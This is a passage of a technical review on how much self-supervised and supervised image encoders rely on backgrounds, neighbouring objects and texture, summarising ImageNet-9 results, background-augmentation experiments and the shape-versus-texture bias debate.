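Ordinary test photographs usually show objects in their typical surroundings, such as fish in water or cows on grass, so I-JEPA's recognition score doesn't show how much the model depends on the background. To measure that, researchers have to pair objects with backgrounds that don't match. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built a widely used test for this, called ImageNet-9, by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds.

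### How ImageNet-9 works

The test merges 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each of the nine has 450 test images. In every image, a person has drawn a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the object. A segmentation algorithm called GrabCut traces the object's outline. Xiao and colleagues removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand, then made seven altered versions of it.

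| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Bounding box filled with black | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Bounding box filled with repeated strips of background | Unchanged |
| No-FG | Outline filled with black | Unchanged |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From another image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From an image of a random class |
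| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From an image of the next class in a fixed order |

The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (Ryali, Schwab and Morcos, 2021) reports accuracies of 81.8% on Mixed-Same and 70.7% on Mixed-Rand for a MoCo v2 encoder. The gap is 11.1 points, which means the encoder classified about 450 fewer of the 4,050 test images correctly on Mixed-Rand.

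The same encoder scored 92.7% on the original images. Measuring the drop from those images to Mixed-Rand would have doubled the apparent effect, but half of that drop has nothing to do with the class of the background. Objects in both mixed versions have rough edges from pasting and sometimes carry traces of their old surroundings.

The gap measures only how much a model relies on backgrounds that are typical of a class. If strange backgrounds of any kind confuse the model, its accuracy falls on both mixed versions and the gap may stay small. The gap also depends on both the encoder and the classifier, so an encoder can encode a lot about the background without widening the gap if the classifier gives that information little weight.

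### Networks trained with labels

Networks trained with labels also rely on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues found gaps of 6 to 14 points in networks trained on all of ImageNet's labels, and 13 to 22 points in networks trained on the nine merged classes. For 87.5% of the objects, they found a background that made a classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's.

Backgrounds alone also carry a lot of information about the class. Networks trained only on pictures with the object removed classified such pictures with roughly 40% to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

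More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps. Among the networks trained on all of ImageNet, the least accurate (67.9% on ImageNet) had a gap of 13.6 points and the most accurate (80.0%) had a gap of 7.8, but one with 77.6% accuracy had a gap of only 6.0. The more accurate networks were also better at predicting the class from the background alone. They had evidently learned more about both objects and backgrounds, and they usually predicted the object's class when the two conflicted.

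It is not clear why training on all of ImageNet gives smaller gaps than training on nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that dividing the nine classes into finer ones reduced the gap by 2.3 points, and that using more images barely changed it.

### Does the training objective predict the gap?

Ryali and colleagues ran the same test on four networks with the same architecture. One was trained with labels, and the other three with the self-supervised methods MoCo v2, BYOL and SwAV. SwAV groups images into clusters and trains the encoder to predict one view's cluster from another view.

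| | Supervised | MoCo v2 | BYOL | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 76.4 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 72.2 |
| Original (%) | 95.6 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Only-BG-T (%) | 16.3 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 15.8 |
| No-FG (%) | 45.9 | 37.8 | 43.9 | 41.3 |
| Only-FG (%) | 86.8 | 74.4 | 83.5 | 79.4 |
| Mixed-Same (%) | 86.2 | 81.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 |
| Mixed-Rand (%) | 78.9 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 71.3 |
| Mixed-Next (%) | 77.2 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 69.0 |
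| Background gap (points) | 7.3 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 10.9 |

Networks with similar accuracy on pasted objects have similar gaps here, whatever their training objective. BYOL and the supervised network both scored 86.2% on Mixed-Same, and their gaps differ by 0.7 points. MoCo v2 and SwAV scored about 82%, and their gaps differ by 0.2 points, although only MoCo v2 uses negative pairs. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs predicts the gap less well. BYOL and SwAV differ by half a point on ImageNet, but their gaps differ by more than four points.

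The comparison covers only four networks, and the test itself partly produces the match, because a model that easily recognises cut-out objects will do well on both mixed versions. But the result is hard to reconcile with the theory that the contrastive loss is unusually prone to encoding backgrounds.

Longer training did not make the self-supervised models ignore backgrounds. When Ryali and colleagues trained each model for several times as long, its ImageNet accuracy rose, but BYOL's gap grew from 6.6 to 9.1 points and SwAV's from 10.9 to 11.4. MoCo v2's gap shrank from 11.1 to 10.0. Ryali and colleagues speculate that MoCo v2 improved because it compares each image with 65,536 negatives, some of which happen to have similar backgrounds.

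The gaps were much larger in *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*, where smaller networks trained on the ImageNet-9 images themselves had gaps of 20.6 points with MoCo v2 and 21.3 with BYOL. Again the two methods barely differed. Their accuracy on the original images was 89.2% and 87.3%. Xiao and colleagues trained supervised networks on a larger set of images from the same nine classes. One had 86.7% accuracy and a gap of 22.0 points, and another had 95.7% accuracy and a gap of 17.3 points. The self-supervised networks' gaps are therefore about as large as those expected of supervised networks with similar accuracy. These experiments differed from those of Ryali and colleagues in the amount of data, the variety of classes and the size of the network, so the comparison does not show which of these differences widened the gap.

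Neither comparison includes a masked autoencoder.

### Showing only the object or only the background

Cadet, Aloufi and colleagues (2023) did include one in *Evaluating The Robustness of Self-Supervised Representations to Background/Foreground Removal*. They used the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation system, to split each image into an object picture and a background picture with no pixels in common. They then measured how well a linear classifier could recognise the class from each encoder's frozen features. The scores below are averages over classes, so that common classes do not dominate.

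| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, whole | Object only | Background only | Caltech-101, whole | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 59 | 54 | 28 | 93 | 89 | 75 |
| SwAV | 65 | 57 | 30 | 91 | 87 | 72 |
| VICReg | 62 | 57 | 28 | 92 | 88 | 73 |
| DINOv2 | 86 | 74 | 31 | 97 | 96 | 89 |
| Masked autoencoder | 46 | 36 | 19 | 69 | 71 | 37 |

The self-supervised SwAV and VICReg encoders beat the supervised one on CIFAR-100 when only the object was visible, by 57% to 54%, so an encoder can encode objects without being trained on labels. However, both also did better on the whole images, and SwAV lost more accuracy than the supervised encoder when the background was removed.

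The masked autoencoder was the weakest model throughout, but its features do not seem especially dependent on backgrounds. On Caltech-101, its accuracy with only the background was about half its accuracy on whole images, compared with about four fifths for the supervised network and about nine tenths for DINOv2.

"Background only" scores can overstate how much a model can recognize from the background alone, because removing an object along its outline leaves a hole in the object's shape. On ImageNet-9, Ryali and colleagues' supervised network was right 45.9% of the time on No-FG, where the outline remains, but only 16.3% of the time on Only-BG-T, which removes the object's whole bounding box to hide the outline. This also removes some background next to the object, which may account for part of the difference. Some of DINOv2's 89% on Caltech-101 backgrounds could therefore come from recognizing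 silhouettes.

Comparing these models also can't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the supervised, SwAV and VICReg encoders are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, while DINOv2 is a very large vision transformer trained on far more images.

A further test examined which images lie close together in each representation. In the masked autoencoder's representation, more than 80% of an image's nearest neighbours had been altered in the same way, so object pictures were mostly near other object pictures, and background pictures near other background pictures. In the supervised and DINOv2 representations, the figure was about 40% for whole images and object pictures. Large black areas evidently affected distances more in the masked autoencoder's features. This is consistent with its training to predict pixels, which rewards recording large differences in brightness.

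### Replacing backgrounds during training

Comparing finished models can show only a correlation. Ryali and colleagues went further and altered the backgrounds of some training views, while leaving each method's loss as it was. They tried three alterations:

- *Removal* fills everything outside the object with a random shade of grey.
- *Random backgrounds* fills it with the background of another photograph.
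- *Swaps*, which needs negative pairs and so works only with MoCo v2, gives the two views of an image different random backgrounds. It also adds a negative that has the same background as the first view but part of some other photograph where the object was. A model that matches images by their grass will then pick the wrong one.

Altering about 10% to 30% of the views generally worked well. In the table, the gaps and the first column of ImageNet scores are for the shorter training runs.

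| | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy, longer training (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 11.1 |
| with removal | 69.1 | 71.9 | 76.3 | 7.7 |
| with swaps | 69.5 | 72.2 | 84.1 | 3.8 |
| BYOL | 72.7 | 73.8 | 79.6 | 6.6 |
| with removal | 73.3 | 74.6 | 83.2 | 5.4 |
| with random backgrounds | 73.9 | 74.8 | 85.5 | 4.6 |
| SwAV | 72.2 | 74.9 | 71.3 | 10.9 |
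| with removal | 73.6 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 9.0 |
| with random backgrounds | 73.4 | 76.1 | 77.0 | 9.3 |

Most of the gains on ImageNet were between one and two points, and they brought SwAV within 0.3 points of the supervised network's 76.4%. The background gap shrank much more. Swaps removed about two thirds of MoCo v2's gap, leaving it smaller than the supervised network's. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is thus a poor measure of how much a model relies on backgrounds, because the background in those photographs usually matches the object.

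The benefit was greater when labels were scarce. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, background swaps improved linear-probe accuracy by 4.0 points for MoCo v2, random backgrounds improved it by 3.4 points for BYOL, and background removal improved it by 4.2 points for SwAV. A classifier with only about 13 examples of each class cannot easily learn which features to ignore, so it helps if the encoder already gives less weight to the irrelevant ones.

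Ryali and colleagues added one component at a time to MoCo v2 to find the source of the improvement. Random backgrounds in one of the two views raised ImageNet accuracy from 67.7% to 68.3%. Using them in both raised it to 69.1%, and adding the negative with the matching background raised it to 69.7%. Grey backgrounds in one view barely helped (67.8%), but grey backgrounds throughout raised accuracy to 69.3%. MoCo v2 reuses earlier views as negatives, so when many of them have grey backgrounds, a grey background no longer helps to identify the other view of the same image. Part of the benefit of removing backgrounds therefore seems to come from the negatives too.

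These experiments are good evidence that models rely on the background because it helps them match views. Making the background useless for matching reduced that reliance, while the architecture, the photographs and the loss stayed the same. The experiments do not rule out the loss as a contributing cause. It rewards any feature that two views share, and the alterations change what the views share, so reliance would be expected to fall whether or not the loss is partly responsible.

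Ryali and colleagues then tried the same background alterations on two training methods that do not compare views. A supervised network went from 76.4% to at most 76.6%, even with more than three times the usual training. A network trained to identify how far an image had been rotated reached 36.1% without altered backgrounds and did no better with them. They suggest that the alterations help mainly when training compares images, because the network can then use backgrounds as a shortcut for placing two images close together or far apart.

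That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it covers only accuracy on ordinary photographs. Ryali and colleagues did not report background gaps for the altered supervised and rotation networks. Xiao and colleagues trained a supervised network entirely on objects with random backgrounds, and it relied on backgrounds much less than a network trained on the original images. It scored 17.3 points higher on Mixed-Rand but lower on the original images. Training on random backgrounds can therefore reduce a supervised network's reliance on backgrounds without making it more accurate on ordinary photographs.

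A model that ignores backgrounds is also worse at tasks that need them. On Places205, where the task is to name the type of scene, swapping backgrounds reduced MoCo v2's accuracy from 28.7% to 25.8%, and removing them reduced BYOL's from 44.5% to 40.0%. These alterations evidently removed some background information from the features, or at least made it harder to recover with a linear probe.

### What the masks assume

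All these methods require locating the object. Ryali and colleagues used a saliency detector, which marks the part of an image most likely to attract attention, and trained it without human labels. They started with an encoder trained with BYOL on ImageNet, then trained it to refine rough masks from older, hand-designed methods. Replacing this detector with one trained on 10,553 hand-drawn masks barely changed the results. But using a saliency detector relies on the object of interest also being the conspicuous one, which is much more likely in ImageNet than in a crowded street.

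Zhao, Wu and colleagues had tried a similar idea, called DiLo, about a year earlier in *Distilling Localization for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020). They first examined images that contrastive models misclassified and found that many were close, in the representation space, to images with similar backgrounds. DiLo cuts out the salient object and pastes it onto a new background.

| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Original method | DiLo, hand-designed masks | DiLo, masks from a network trained on labelled masks |
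|---|---|---|---|
| Instance discrimination | 56.5 | 59.3 | 62.9 |
| CMC | 63.4 | 65.0 | 66.9 |
| MoCo | 60.6 | 62.8 | 65.0 |
| MoCo v2 | 67.5 | 67.9 | 69.2 |

Better masks helped every method in the table, all of which are contrastive. With MoCo v2, most of the benefit depended on a mask network trained on about 10,000 labelled images, so the training still relied on human knowledge of what counts as an object. This is compatible with Ryali and colleagues' finding that mask quality hardly matters, because their label-free detector was already close to the supervised one. Very rough masks work less well, but beyond some point more precision adds little.

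DiLo also shows that surroundings are useful up to a point. Pasting 30% of the images raised MoCo's accuracy by 2.2 points, while pasting all of them lowered it by 13. When Zhao and colleagues masked out the background in the network's final layer, accuracy fell by 19 points. One reason may be that a model trained only on cut-outs is then tested on ordinary photographs. Zhao and colleagues did not measure a background gap, so we cannot tell from their scores how far DiLo reduced reliance on backgrounds.

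CAST, from Selvaraju, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *CASTing Your Model*, leaves the backgrounds in place. It makes two changes to MoCo. Each crop must include at least 20% of the salient area, and an additional loss penalises the model for matching views by the wrong regions:

$$L_{\text{att}} = 1 - \frac{G \cdot M}{\lVert G \rVert \, \lVert M \rVert}$$

*M* is the saliency mask, and *G* is a heat map of the regions that most increase the similarity between the two views. The loss is zero when *M* and *G* have the same pattern. Selvaraju and colleagues trained on COCO scenes, where two crops often show different objects, then fitted a linear classifier on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-9.

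| | Original (%) | Only-FG (%) | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 72.6 | 30.4 | 45.8 | 30.4 | 15.3 |
| with constrained crops | 74.8 | 33.7 | 52.6 | 39.1 | 13.5 |
| with crops and attention loss (CAST) | 77.3 | 43.3 | 54.4 | 39.9 | 14.5 |

CAST raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 9.5 points but reduced the gap by only 0.8. It mostly improved the recognition of pasted objects on any background. As a proportion of Mixed-Same accuracy, the gap fell from about a third to about a quarter.

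The constrained crops account for nearly all the improvement on random backgrounds. But those crops alone did not increase the overlap between the heat maps and the salient objects, which averaged 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attention loss raised the overlap to 0.41 but added less than a point on random backgrounds. A heat map that covers the object is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped relying on the background. The result also supports the view that crops cause much of the problem on scene images. Crops seem to matter less on ImageNet, where Ryali and colleagues found that forcing crops to include the salient object gave no further benefit once they had altered the backgrounds.

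CAST takes its masks from DeepUSPS, a detector its makers described as unsupervised. Ryali and colleagues point out that DeepUSPS starts from a network trained on ImageNet class labels and labelled street scenes. When they started it from random weights instead, its masks were worse than the rough ones used to train it.

*Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* avoids outside detectors by using the contrastive model itself. A first round of training produces an encoder, and a heat map marks the regions that best distinguish each image from other images. In a second round, an image *x*₁ is blended with a background *b* from another image:

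$$x' = m \odot x_1 + (1 - m) \odot b$$

Here *m* is the heat map, scaled from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A region where the first model's heat map has intermediate values is only partly replaced. The study compared this method with pasting objects cut out along their true outlines.

| | MoCo v2 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, ordinary training (points) | 20.6 | 21.3 |
| Gap, model's own masks | 17.2 | 17.5 |
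| Gap, true masks | 12.5 | 14.4 |
| Mixed-Rand, ordinary training (%) | 60.3 | 58.0 |
| Mixed-Rand, model's own masks | 66.9 | 63.8 |
| Mixed-Rand, true masks | 72.0 | 70.5 |

The method's own masks gave less than half the reduction that the true masks gave for MoCo v2, and a little over half for BYOL. They also rely on the disputed assumption that whatever best distinguishes an image from others is the object. If a model has learned to tell photographs apart by their backgrounds, its heat map may keep the background and replace the object. The paper reports a mild form of this in photographs of birds, where the map marks the branches along with the birds. The method still works to some extent on ImageNet-9, which suggests that the object was already distinctive to an ordinary contrastive encoder in most of those images.

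Masked reconstruction has no views to match, so an intervention has to change the prediction task. Sick and colleagues did this by giving object patches more weight in the loss, which made a masked autoencoder more robust to changed backgrounds. They left the images unchanged, but their method also depended on a model that could already locate objects.

### Objects without their usual neighbours

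Much of this evidence comes from convolutional networks trained before 2022. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including DINOv3, and looked at the other objects in the picture, a part of the surroundings that ImageNet-9 leaves out. For example, a toaster usually appears near a microwave and hardly ever near a car.

They measured how typical a pair of objects is by normalised pointwise mutual information:

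$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

In this formula, *p*(*a*) is the fraction of images that contain object *a*, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the fraction that contain both objects. The score is 1 if the two objects only appear together, 0 if they are independent, and close to −1 if they almost never appear together. For example, if each object appears in 10% of images and they are independent, they will appear together in about 1%. If they instead appear together in 5% of images, the score is 0.54, and if they appear together in 0.2%, it is −0.26.

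For each kind of object, Gairola and colleagues compared COCO photographs that contain its typical neighbours with those that contain its least typical ones. They also generated 5,523 synthetic scenes, because many combinations, such as a toaster and a giraffe, do not occur in COCO. The table gives F1 scores, which penalize both missed objects and false alarms, for a base-sized DINOv3 encoder.

| F1 (%) | Photographs, typical | Photographs, atypical | Synthetic, typical | Synthetic, atypical |
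|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, linear probe | 71.8 | 63.2 | 63.5 | 39.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 79.8 | 74.3 | 89.7 | 67.5 |
| Fine-tuned with pasted objects | 80.2 | 76.1 | 93.8 | 94.4 |

The frozen encoder lost 8.6 points on photographs of objects with unusual neighbours and 23.9 points on the synthetic scenes, so scale has not removed the dependence on context. Gairola and colleagues also found this dependence in object detectors and in models trained on captioned images, with losses of 5 to 11 points on photographs, so it is not limited to self-supervised learning.

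In the simplest synthetic scenes, where the object is alone and only the background varies, the fine-tuned DINOv3 scored 91.3% with typical backgrounds and 92.0% with atypical ones. With four other objects in the picture, it scored 88.6% when they were typical and 48.0% when they were not. Neighbouring objects therefore affected this model much more than the background did. People who listed what they could see in an earlier version of the scenes named the main object about as often when its neighbours were impossible (97.3%) as when it stood alone (98.3%), which suggests that the odd scenes were not just badly drawn. The fine-tuned model's rate fell from 98% to 67%.

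Some of these losses arise after pretraining. Both the linear probe and the fine-tuned model learned from labelled COCO images, in which toasters and microwaves appear together, so the classifier could have learned the association even if the encoder represented each object separately. Fine-tuning on images with extra objects pasted in removed the loss on synthetic scenes but only reduced it from 5.5 to 4.1 points on real photographs, so the synthetic scenes may overstate both the size of the problem and the benefit of this fine-tuning.

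The other recent approach, used in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, is to generate new backgrounds instead of borrowing them. On the Waterbirds dataset, accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background was 92.5% when the generated images served as positive pairs, and 89.6% when they served only as extra labelled examples, so matching the images helped beyond the variety they added. But the encoder was already trained on ImageNet, and the later stages used labels for both the class and the background. An existing method with the same labels and no generated images reached 91.6%, so the new backgrounds probably made little difference.

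### An experiment to separate the loss from the data

The interventions don't separate two possible reasons for an encoder to rely on the background. In an ordinary photograph, both views share the background, so a loss that matches views can reward encoding it. The background also predicts the class across the dataset, so any model or classifier that learns from many images can use it. Giving each view its own random background removes both properties at once.

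An experiment could separate them by pasting the same objects onto backgrounds chosen in four ways, so that any faults in the pasting affect every condition equally.

| Background of the two views | Shared by the views? | Predicts the class? |
|---|---|---|
| One background from the object's own class | Yes | Yes |
| One background from a random class | Yes | No |
| Two different backgrounds from the object's own class | Only in general type | Yes |
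| Two different backgrounds from random classes | No | No |

Researchers would then train contrastive, self-distilled, masked and supervised models of the same size on each version, for the same number of steps. If the reward for shared features is responsible, the contrastive and self-distilled encoders should recognise objects poorly in the first two conditions, whether or not the background predicts the class. Sharing should affect the supervised models much less. If the statistics of the dataset are responsible, all the models should do worse in the first and third conditions.

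The choice of test would matter as much as the choice of images. A linear probe trained on ordinary photographs can learn to use the background because it helps predict the label, so the probe's gap would reflect both the encoder and the probe's own training. A second probe, trained on objects with random backgrounds, would gain nothing from using the background, so its accuracy would show how much information about the object the encoder had kept. In rotation prediction, random backgrounds also broke the link between object and background but did not improve accuracy, which weakly suggests that sharing between views matters more than that link. But that network was small and inaccurate, and nobody measured its gap.

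## How much do the representations depend on texture?

Swapping the background leaves the object's surface as it was. A model could therefore recognise every pasted dog in ImageNet-9 from its fur, without encoding the animal's outline. Testing for this requires pictures whose shape suggests one class and whose texture suggests another. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 of them. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network.)

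### A cat with elephant skin

They used style transfer, in which an algorithm keeps the main contours of one image and redraws its fine patterns to match another. The contours came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, in 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. The patterns came from 48 texture images, which showed patches of skin or fur for animals and, for many manufactured objects, many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side.

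The researchers kept only source images that four networks trained on ImageNet labels all classified correctly. One of these networks, ResNet-50, gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71% for an ordinary photograph of a cat. When the cat had the texture of elephant skin, the network's top prediction was "Indian elephant", at 64%.

An answer can match the shape ("cat"), the texture ("elephant") or neither. The shape bias ignores answers that match neither:

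$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

The ten people who took this test had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four networks had between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Small differences between papers mean little because papers combine the results for the 16 categories in different ways. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median.

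Texture is useful for classifying ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network whose features each cover at most 9 by 9 pixels, too small an area to show an object's outline. The correct class was among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer helped predict the class. When trained on these pictures, the small-patch network reached 10.0%, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0% and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The same architecture can therefore favour texture or shape, depending on its training images.

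### Results for self-supervised networks

If ImageNet's labels caused the texture bias, encoders trained without them should have less of it. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) compared eight self-supervised networks with 24 supervised ones in *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*. All eight self-supervised networks were contrastive and based on ResNet-50, and three were versions of SimCLR.

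Most of the self-supervised networks had the same strong texture bias as the supervised ones. SimCLR's bias was weaker, with 58.3% to 61.2% texture decisions, but the supervised network Inception-V3 was in the same range, at 60.7%.

Self-supervised and supervised networks also made mistakes on the same images. After accounting for chance, the errors of the two groups overlapped about as much as errors within either group did, and much more than any network's errors overlapped with people's. Some of this overlap may come from the final classifier, which every network had learned from ImageNet labels.

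Geirhos and colleagues left open whether SimCLR's weaker bias came from its loss or its augmentations.

### What the score leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not show how often a model recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, illustrate this with two imaginary models. On 1,000 images, their example works out as follows:

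| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 900 | 80% |
| Model B | 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% |

Model B recognises each cue ten times as often as Model A, but their scores are identical.

The shape bias score can also rise when a model gives fewer texture answers but hardly any more shape answers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), a ResNet-50 pretrained on rotation prediction had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. The rotation model gave the shape answer on 14.2% of images and the texture answer on 29.8%, compared with 13.5% and 48.2% for the supervised model.

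### Crops, colours and objectives

Hermann and colleagues suspected that random cropping was a source of texture bias, because a crop often cuts off part of an object's outline but leaves plenty of its surface. When they trained four supervised architectures with central crops instead of random ones, shape bias rose in all four, by 4.6 to 9.3 points. The random crops covered 8% to 100% of the image, the same range as SimCLR's. View-matching methods depend on cropping more than on any other augmentation, so a source of texture bias is built into their training.

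Changing an image's appearance had the opposite effect. The table shows a supervised ResNet-50, with each row adding one change to those above it.

| Training | Shape bias (%) | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 |
| + colour changes | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 |
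| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 |
| + changes applied more often | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 |
| + three times the training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 |

Here the network did get better at shape, since its shape answers more than tripled. Its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet classes also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. But its accuracy fell by 5.5 points on ordinary photographs, where texture is often a valid clue.

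To compare training objectives, Hermann and colleagues froze each pretrained ResNet-50 and trained a new classifier on top of it with ImageNet labels. Exemplar, like SimCLR, trains the network to represent different crops of one image similarly, but the only colour change it makes is to turn some crops grey. BigBiGAN trains an encoder alongside a network that generates images.

| Pretraining | Shape bias (%) | Shape answers (%) | Texture answers (%) |
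|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 21.9 | 13.5 | 48.2 |
| Labels, with SimCLR's augmentations | 40.4 | 23.1 | 34.0 |
| SimCLR | 37.0 | 17.3 | 29.4 |
| Rotation prediction | 32.3 | 14.2 | 29.8 |
| BigBiGAN | 31.9 | 17.7 | 37.7 |
| Exemplar | 14.4 | 7.5 | 44.7 |

SimCLR had the highest shape bias of the unsupervised methods, but a supervised network with the same augmentations scored 3.4 points higher. Giving the supervised network SimCLR's augmentations raised its shape bias by 18.5 points, though that network also copied SimCLR's long training schedule, which may account for some of the gain. Exemplar matches views, as SimCLR does, but its shape bias was more than 22 points lower. These comparisons are the best available answer to the question that Geirhos and colleagues left open, and they suggest that the augmentations affect shape bias more than the objective does.

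Architecture had mixed effects. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with local attention, the operation that transformers use, lowered its shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%. But AlexNet, an older and less accurate convolutional network, had a shape bias 8 to 16 percentage points higher than ResNet-50's under each of the three training objectives tested on both.

All these scores measure the classifier's answers, not everything the encoder represents. When Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the cue-conflict images themselves, using features from a late layer of a supervised ResNet-50, it identified the shape 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing, and the texture 80.9% of the time.

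### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the cue-conflict test was unfair. A "chair texture" contains colours and recognisable pieces of chairs, so it is not purely texture. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does. People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

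In their own test, they damage one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. Cutting the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the tiles disrupts an object's overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up its parts. A bilateral filter smooths fine patterns but keeps strong edges, and converting the image to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written names. The table gives accuracy on the damaged images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

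| | Overall shape damaged | Local shape damaged | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| Vision transformer, trained on labels | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. The 6-by-6 shuffling result is good evidence that these networks need more than texture, because the tiles keep their texture but the basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy.

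The comparison between shape and texture is less convincing because the shuffling and the filter differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues measured that 6-by-6 shuffling left about 18% of the shape information, whereas the filter left about 52% of the texture. A network could lose less accuracy under the filter only because the filter removes less. They acknowledge that no filter removes one cue completely and leaves the others intact.

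The two tests also measure different things. A network that has learned both shape and texture can still recognize objects when one cue is weakened, even if it classifies by texture when the two conflict. So the basic ResNet-50 can retain 80% of its accuracy on smoothed photographs and also classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

None of the models in this comparison learned from images alone. CLIP, which matches photographs with their captions, comes closest, and its results were very similar to people's. The supervised networks still provide evidence about architecture. When local shape was damaged, a modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy ResNet-50 retained, to almost the same level as the vision transformer's.

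### Showing each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues found direct evidence that the texture cue in cue-conflict images also carries shape information. Across many networks, success at naming the texture was related to success with silhouettes and line drawings. The two should be unrelated if the cue contained only texture. People also found the textures hard to identify. Agreement between people was 0.29 for the textures and 0.73 for the shapes, where 1 is perfect agreement.

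Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, does not put the cues in conflict. It has 6,000 images in 20 classes, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. Each test picture contains either the shape or the texture. The network ranks all its possible classes, and its sensitivity to a cue is the average of one divided by the rank of the correct class:

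$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

If the correct class comes first for half the images and fourth for the rest, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. Reporting a separate value for each cue distinguishes Model A from Model B. Shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of both sensitivities.

A ResNet-50 trained on labels, with random crops as the only augmentation, had a texture preference of 0.49 on the new test, which is almost neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Three contrastive networks with the same architecture had a significantly stronger shape preference than this baseline on the new test (*p* = 0.009), but the difference was not significant on the cue-conflict test (*p* = 0.684). DINOv2 preferred shape on both tests.

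The contrastive result is hard to attribute to the contrastive loss because it covers only three networks, and their training included texture-altering augmentations, such as blur, that the baseline lacked. Kim and colleagues suggest that these networks learn to rely on shape by matching blurred views. They also defend their test partly by showing that it gives the results they expected from each kind of training, so those results don't independently confirm the expectations.

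REFINED-BIAS cannot completely replace the original test either. Hourglasses may be easier to recognise than strawberries, and a network that recognises both equally well could still follow texture when the cues conflict.

Part of the 2018 finding still holds. Ordinary ImageNet training makes networks follow local patterns much more than people do when shape and texture disagree. The size of the gap is doubtful because the images favoured texture and the icons may have favoured shape. Comparisons between networks are more reliable because every network classified the same flawed images, but their results can also change with the test. For example, networks trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to an image seem biased towards shape on the cue-conflict images but show no such effect on REFINED-BIAS. The critics' strongest evidence is against the idea that convolutional networks are biased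 towards texture because of their architecture, which Geirhos and colleagues had also rejected.

### Recent transformers

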